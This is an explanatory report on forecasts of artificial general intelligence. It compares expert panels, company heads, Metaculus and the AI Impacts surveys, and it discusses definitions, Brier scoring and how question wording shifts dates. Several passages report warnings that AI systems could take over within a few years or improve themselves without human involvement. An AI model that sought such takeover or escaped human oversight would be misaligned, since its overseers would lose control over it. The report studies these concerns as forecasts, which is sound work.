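# Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence for the 2020s and Beyond: What Forecasters Expect and How Reliable They Are

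## What does it mean to forecast AGI as a megatrend?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does a single job such as filtering spam or recognising faces. The leading systems of 2026 fit neither description well. The same model can pass a law exam and write working software, but fail at something a child finds easy. There is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived.

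AI researchers give dates for AGI in surveys, company heads give them in interviews, and hobbyists and professionals post probabilities on forecasting websites. Government planners write foresight reports about megatrends, the large, slow changes that will shape the next few decades, and nearly all of these reports now include AI.

### Megatrends and foresight reports

The word *megatrend* became popular through John Naisbitt's 1982 book *Megatrends: Ten New Directions Transforming Our Lives*. His ten directions, listed in full on the web page *John Naisbitt & Patricia Aburdene*, included the shifts from an industrial to an information society and from hierarchies to networks. Naisbitt identified them from events that were already happening. Block's *Megatrends*, an account of the Naisbitt Group's method, describes how the firm monitored local newspapers and trade journals for such events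 and then placed them in a larger social context.

Later definitions keep that feature. *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* (Rostami-Tabar and Madden, 2026) condenses ten published trends reports into 25 megatrends, and defines a trend as something that began in the past, is happening now and has enough momentum to continue. The European Commission's *What is the Megatrends Hub* likewise requires a global force that is observable now and will probably matter "for a few decades". According to Encyclopedia.pub, some researchers set a minimum of fifteen years.

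The spread of AI easily passes this test, but AGI does not because nobody can yet point to it and measure its momentum. The way foresight authors write about the two reflects this difference.

*Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), confidently predicts that AI "will transform almost all industries", create some kinds of job and eliminate others. It defines AGI as a system that may one day match or exceed a human being's understanding and capacity to learn. Its chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 places autopilots, spam filters and autonomous vehicles along the way, but has only a short note at the AGI end: "AGI emergence and capability are unclear."

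European planners mostly don't use the term AGI. ESPAS's *Global Trends to 2040* (2024), produced jointly by nine EU institutions and bodies, says in its technology chapter that generative AI could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded. The chapter mentions an extreme risk of AI "taking over", but not AGI. The European Commission's page on its technology megatrend, *Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity*, last updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AGI either. The British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible, and includes growing dependence on AI among 22 trends out to 2055. Rostami-Tabar and Madden do briefly mention AGI, as a potential existential threat within the broader trend of "AI-enabled transformation".

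Forecasters who look for developments already under way will tend to miss an event that has not happened yet, even if it is near. These omissions are therefore not forecasts that AGI is far off.

### A threshold and a matter of degree

The same name covers two different kinds of forecast. One is about the growth of AI in particular fields, which is a matter of degree, so a forecaster can predict a quantity at a given date. Rostami-Tabar and Madden reproduce figures for the share of US businesses with paid AI subscriptions at the start of 2026, which ranged from about 25% in accommodation and food services to 75% in technology. A forecast of 40% for construction, where the figure was 32%, would have been somewhat wrong. Most forecasts for particular industries are of this kind.

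The arrival of AGI is a threshold event, so forecasters estimate how likely it is to happen by a given date. RAND (2025), with the Centre for Future Generations, treats AGI this way and finds a plausible window between 2030 and 2040, or potentially earlier.

Steady growth in capability is the main reason people expect AI to cross the threshold. But evidence about the trend can be misleading about the threshold, and vice versa. AI could transform accounting, radiology and customer service through narrow tools without any system being general, and a laboratory could build a general system while most restaurants still had no AI subscription.

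Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that capabilities may stay "jagged", meaning superb in some domains and poor in others. In that case, there may be no single moment that looks like AGI's arrival, and the date will depend heavily on how AGI is defined.

### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, describe eight kinds of definition. (They say that language models drafted most of the text and that the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Three families matter most for reading forecasts.

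One family of definitions is based on economically valuable work. The best-known comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as a system that can do most such work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues object that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. RAND narrows the definition to "economically useful cognitive work", which excludes plumbing and nursing care.

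Stricter definitions require AI to outperform people at every task. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a single exception is enough to delay it. Sarma and colleagues use HLMI in this sense in their summary, but their chapter on definitions gives an older and much easier standard, under which machines need only carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. The surveys of researchers also cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when every occupation is fully automatable, which respondents put decades later than HLMI.

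The last family of definitions is based on AI's effects, regardless of its skill. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A collection of powerful but narrow systems might meet this definition, but an AGI that nobody was allowed to use would not.

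Other definitions focus on one ability the forecaster considers decisive, such as automating nearly all AI research or pursuing complex goals without human guidance. Some researchers have tried to replace the threshold with a score. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed grading AI against a well-educated adult on ten cognitive domains drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the largest gaps. A score like this makes AGI a matter of degree again, but forecasting when it will reach 100% brings back the threshold.

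### Capability, deployment and societal change

Even people who agree on a definition can be forecasting different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** companies build the ability into widely used products and ways of working.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

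Computer scientists usually forecast AI's capabilities, while economists usually forecast the transformation it will cause. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

How long the gaps last is an open question. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be so slow, because software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that deployment can be fast, and the long delay with electricity came between adoption and productivity gains. The self-deployment suggestion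 is more serious, but there is no historical precedent to check it against.

A forecast of the capability stage could come true some time before outsiders could confirm it. A company can hold a system back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, and Sarma and colleagues think the broad real-world abilities that matter most may be hard to verify in a laboratory anyway.

### What a usable forecast contains

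In early 2025, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, describes the leaders' definition of AGI as "unclear" in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of expert forecasts. Such a prediction may be sincere and well informed, but it is very hard to check because it lacks a defined event, a probability for each date, and a resolution rule, which is a procedure fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

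The forecasting website Metaculus supplies all of these. Its users have answered a question about AGI nearly 2,000 times. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of February 2026, their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The rule for resolving the question has four conditions, one of which involves robotics.

The 50% point is the median date. With a median of 2033, the forecast puts a quarter of the probability before the end of 2029, another quarter in the four years after that, and half later than 2033 or never. People often misread this as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2033. Forecasters prefer medians to averages partly because a list of years that includes "never" has no average. In a survey, each respondent has their own median date, and the published figure summarises the whole group, so it can hide disagreement between people who expect AGI next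 year and people who expect it in several centuries.

A forecasting website has to resolve its questions by conditions that a stranger could verify, and these never quite capture what people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that narrower definitions are easier to meet, so such questions probably yield earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus rule too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind other AI abilities, and too lax because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific ideas. An AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The rule could therefore make the date too early or too late, depending on how quickly robotics catches up.

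### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain.

Calibration alone is a low bar, because a person can reach it by quoting the average rate for everything. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

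$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each answer the same five questions, and that four of the five events happen. Ana gives 80% every time. Her four hits cost 0.04 each and her miss costs 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Ben is certain of everything and gives 100% every time. His hits cost nothing, but his one miss costs a full point, so he averages 0.20 and does worse than Ana despite "getting four right". Carla gives 90% to the four events that happen and 10% to the one that does not, and averages 0.01. Ana's calibration was perfect on these questions, but Carla could tell them apart. (Five questions are far too few to judge anyone. A real test needs dozens at least.)

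AGI is a single event, so forecasts of it are awkward to score this way. A forecast of exactly 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the event happens or not, so the median date, which is the number usually quoted, is the only point in a forecast whose score doesn't depend on the outcome. A 25% chance by 2029, for example, will score about 0.06 if AGI has not arrived by then and about 0.56 if it has, where lower is better. Even so, a single result could easily be luck.

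Any real test of AGI forecasters must therefore use their answers to other questions. Sarma and colleagues note that the Metaculus community has been well calibrated on questions resolved so far, but that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about something unprecedented. They count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scenarios

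Foresight reports often contain scenarios instead of probabilities. Scenarios are coherent stories about how the future might go. ODNI ends *Global Trends 2040* with five of them and warns that they are "not intended to be predictions".

A newer set of scenarios deals with AI alone. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British officials five futures built from six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how widely people adopt it and whether countries cooperate. The method dates from the office's first set, begun in 2023. Staff combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, discarded implausible ones until 13 remained, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. By 2030, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in two of the 2026 scenarios, matches most people at most cognitive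 tasks in another two, and beats experts at virtually all of them in the fifth, "Take-Off".

By the definition of AGI at the start of this section, three of those five futures contain AGI or something very close to it by 2030. This doesn't imply a 60% chance of AGI, because the experts picked the five for variety and the Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any of them is. The office expects the real future to mix elements of each scenario, and the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government. They are useful for testing whether a policy would still work in each future. They were never meant to be scored for accuracy, and nobody will be able to do so in 2031.

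Sarma and colleagues would like governments to treat AGI forecasts in much the same way. They argue that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and can prepare for early AGI the same way. This is persuasive for preparations that cost little or would be useful anyway, but it helps less with expensive choices. A government deciding whether to redesign its schools or pensions around the arrival of AGI in 2030 needs to know whether the chance is nearer 5% or 50%, and scenarios cannot provide that estimate.

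## When do forecasters now expect AGI?

As of early December 2026, published dates for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Company heads and full-time AI forecasters mostly expect it before 2030, while the largest recent expert panel has a median forecast of 2050 or later. Some forecasters who expect AGI early changed their dates two or three times during 2026, and journalists still cite the old ones, so readers need to know the month a forecast was made as well as the definition of AGI it uses.

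### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the fullest recent results. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the US public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The first waves included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many in the public group were unusually keen survey-takers, and the institute reweighted the public's answers to represent the country. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

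For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Human performance in 2025 sets the bar.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding, because it is not met while good professionals are still better than the system at even one type of office work, or while the system costs too much. A system that a laboratory built but kept in-house would not count either, so the forecast concerns deployment more than capability.

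Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put it at 80%. The experts gave a 25% chance that this agreement, if it comes, will come by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability of agreement at 80%, and their median year, on the same condition, was 2047.

It is easy to misquote the 2050 figure, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not happen this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year by which they think AGI more likely than not is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines medians from separate answers.)

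A footnote to the institute's summary describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires more skill than the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. The two-part definition, which looks stricter, is safer to quote with the 80% figure and the dates because the institute prints them beside it.

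The same panelists expected fast progress in the short run. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expect AI to reach this level on such tasks nearly twenty years before they expect the panel to recognise AGI. They evidently think most of the remaining difficulty lies outside software, or in the last few occupations.

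All three groups also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress the groups expected by the end of the year had happened by spring, so they might well answer differently today.

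### How much change the panel expects

The question that the institute repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact, although the title of its summary refers to timelines. Panelists forecast where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is for the technology of a century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans is at Level 10.

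Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in the first wave, and "technology of the century" by spring 2026. The share of experts who thought Level 8 was most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

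These shifts are modest. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

Experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could matter as much as farming did without first passing the institute's test for AGI.

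### Heads of the AI companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029.

The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reported that Hassabis had shortened his forecast. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June, at Stanford's business school, he estimated three to five years, give or take one. His later estimate of two to three years moved the far end of the range from mid-2031 to late 2029 in about four months. Kanchwala warns that other outlets quote different figures from earlier in the year, some of them longer, so the exact path is in dispute.

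Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few human professionals could pass this test. If Hassabis holds AGI to that standard, his definition is stricter than LEAP's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier, so differences in definition cannot explain the whole gap.

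Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, provisionally estimated on 25 November that "Minimal AGI" had a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. A system could qualify without matching the best scientists or even a very good accountant, so Minimal AGI is an easier target than Hassabis's or LEAP's.

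Kanchwala traces the prediction most often attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to remarks he made at Davos in January 2025. Amodei predicted that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by January 2028. An article that repeats "two to three years" in late 2026 without giving the original date makes the predicted arrival seem much later than it was.

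Amodei's more recent statements are about the process that might lead to such systems. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) describes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development. His main worry was that AI may be close to recursive self-improvement, where models build more powerful successors without human involvement. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

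Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has largely stopped predicting AGI. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The phrase lets a company talk about AGI as if it is already here without committing to a test for it. In the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicts that the company's coming generation of models will be more intelligent than anything else people have ever encountered.

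On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He admitted to having little intuition for how quickly much smarter models would achieve things. His remarks can't be scored as a forecast because the singularity has no agreed threshold and no set date, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

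80,000 Hours gives some weight to company leaders' forecasts because they see the next generation of models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It also discounts their forecasts because they need to raise money and have tended to be too optimistic. Fundraising is a less convincing explanation for their forecasts when a company delays its own training run, though warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

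### Independent forecasters in November 2026

Several independent forecasters brought their dates forward in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They included the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

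Articles from autumn 2026 still repeat an outdated forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group. His January median was late 2029, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April. Both dates were for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is a narrower milestone than AGI.

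In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost everything better than people, by 2030.

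The most alarming statements came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. In Mowshowitz's summary of an interview with Patel, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, says AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, he said the risk of a takeover within three years was high, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first gives the earliest plausible time for a takeover and the second gives a period over which the risk is high.

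Neither is a date for AGI. A takeover would presumably require AI at least as capable as people in most of the ways that matter, so a high risk of takeover by late 2029 implies at least as high a chance of something like AGI by then. AGI could also arrive without a takeover, so anyone who quotes Christiano's three years as a forecast of AGI understates how soon he thinks it might come.

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Mowshowitz notes that a pause would lengthen the timelines. In the same month, Amodei asked for a speed limit on development. If governments or companies impose one, AGI could arrive later than these forecasters expect even if they judged the technology correctly.

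### Metaculus

The Metaculus question on AGI, with its February 2026 median of 2033, asks when a single system will meet all four of these conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose it can use text, images and audio.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
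- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Language models do best on exam questions and short programming problems, so the model car requirement may well determine the date. The question measures something quite different from LEAP's, which is about whole occupations, so the gap between 2033 and the 2050s is not surprising.

In 2020 the community's median forecast put AGI about fifty years away. That estimate then fell steeply, but 80,000 Hours reports that in the year to February 2026 the median date and the date by which the community gives AGI a 25% chance both moved later by two years.

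Other forecasters did the same. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares published forecasts by well-known researchers. It defines AGI as the point when machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Most of these researchers moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published an update moved earlier again.

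The February figure from Metaculus dates from near the start of that last swing, well before METR's November estimate, so it is a poor guide to what the site's users think in December.

### People who expect later dates or reject the question

The LEAP experts and superforecasters, as groups, both expect AGI late. The thousands of AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts also expected it late, with a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence.

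Two of the best-known sceptics about early dates are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together at the research group Epoch AI before founding a company to automate work. In an April 2025 episode of Patel's podcast titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil expected AI that could directly replace a remote worker around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it slightly sooner. FutureSearch singles out Besiroglu as an exception to the general move towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. The interview is now twenty months old, so these dates may no longer reflect their views. Patel himself has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030.

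Others decline to give a date because they think the event is the wrong thing to forecast. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because these depend on how quickly people and organisations put AI to use. On this view, governments and businesses would learn very little about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. The objection is strongest against forecasts of capability. LEAP's definition partly meets it by setting a cost limit and requiring commercial availability.

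### Surveys that give no date for AGI

Two other surveys from 2026 give no date for AGI, though people sometimes treat them as evidence about timelines. On 30 July, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the views of some 350 foreign policy experts on AI in 2035. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, contains no question about when AGI will arrive. CFR told respondents to treat the frontier of AI as "a moving target" and to reason about whatever the leading systems could do by 2035.

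The main question was who will be able to build those systems. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents expected the ability to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle of the scale. CFR thinks the split probably reflects two views of the technology. One group expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make leading models small and cheap.

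This is indirectly relevant to AGI, since many forecasts of early AGI also assume continued returns to computing power. But the 46% do not necessarily expect early AGI, because a respondent could expect costs to stay high and progress to be slow. Most respondents also know diplomacy better than machine learning. CFR recruited them by email from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 39% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America.

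Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (16 October 2026) compares the company's staff with the American public. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve. Making a Nobel-level discovery is only one ability, and a system could have it while still failing at ordinary office work. The staff also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

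### The forecasts compared

The table first lists forecasts that give a date for AGI or something close to it, starting with the earliest. Statements about other events and statements without a date follow. "None" in the last column means the forecaster gave no probability.

| Forecaster | When | What they were forecasting | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive things people can typically do | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
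| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, with no major slowdown | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Amodei (Kanchwala) | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 | None |
| Hassabis (Kanchwala) | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2029; 2033 | 25%; 50% |
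| Erdil | April 2025 | AI that can directly replace a remote worker | Around 2045 | None |
| AI researchers (80,000 Hours) | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Early 2030s; 2047 | 25%; 50% |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that affordable AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Before 2100; if so, 2047 | 80%; 50% |
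| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same event | Before 2100; if so, 2039, 2050 and 2065 | 80%; 25%, 50% and 75% |
| Patel (Mowshowitz) | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk" |
| Altman (Sanders) | December 2026 | The singularity | No date | None |
| Anthropic staff; US adults | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 | 91% and 39% of respondents expect it |
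| Foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal) | April–June 2026 | Who can build leading AI systems in 2035 | No date for AGI | None |

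## How much do the dates depend on how the question is asked?

The 2023 survey that produced the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also produced a date of 2116 for an almost identical event. The researchers came from the same pool, were randomly assigned one of the two questions, and answered in the same two weeks. The two dates are 69 years apart, which is a wider gap than the one between the company heads and LEAP's experts.

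### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, compared with 352 in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

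The survey's response rate was 15%, and people with strong views about AI's future might have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague for this reason, and where they checked for response bias they found nothing that would change the results much. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) have since published a version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The sample is fairly good, and the more serious doubts are about the questions.

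AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newer 2024 survey, and its title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the dates have moved earlier again and that the 2023 survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 no longer reflect what AI researchers think. The 2023 survey is still the best case for studying the effect of wording, because AI Impacts released the anonymised answers and an outside analyst has reanalysed them.

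### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A researcher might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. (These were the median answers among people who had to supply the years.) Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to the three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve *F* rises from 0 towards 1 and has two adjustable parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. For each respondent they choose the values that make the squared misses as small as possible:

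$$\min_{k,\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i;k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the respondent attached to a date *t* years after the survey. The team then averages the curves of all *N* respondents, year by year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j(t)$$

The published median date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. That was 2047 for HLMI (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for full automation of labor, or FAOL (774 respondents). The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

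Averaging the years directly would not work, because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". The team entered these answers as 100 million years, and a few of them raised the average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

The median dates in the 2022 survey were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL, so they moved earlier by 13 and 48 years in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. In the six years before 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than its predecessors, but respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

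The 48-year move is less dramatic than it looks. In Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843. On a curve that flat, a few extra percentage points of probability can bring the 50% date forward by decades. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, whose expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

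### Tasks and occupations

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL differ only in that HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. Both include instructions to respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Researchers surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, so the gap is not a fluke of one sample. Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too.

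Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents expect AI that can do everything better than people to sit unused for several generations. For part of that time, AI would also be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. Probably few respondents pictured this future. More likely, the two questions made them think of different things.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL dates might reflect the risk of a war or a collapse. The size of the gap counts against this explanation. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set dates, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. For disruption alone to explain the difference, researchers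 would need to believe there was at least an 80% chance of a disruption large enough to stop automation.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Most often they chose one in computing or mathematics, the category closest to their own work, followed by jobs in the sciences. A person who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than a person thinking about "every task" in the abstract. It's unclear which date is better, because thinking through examples could correct a careless answer or give one difficult job too much weight.

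Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review such forecasts professionally, make that mistake when they say the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Readers make it too if they take 2116 as the researchers' forecast for the spread of AI through the economy.

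### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also randomly split its respondents between two question formats. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three dates and estimated the probability by each. A consistent person would give the same curve in either format. The table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski reports them.

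| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
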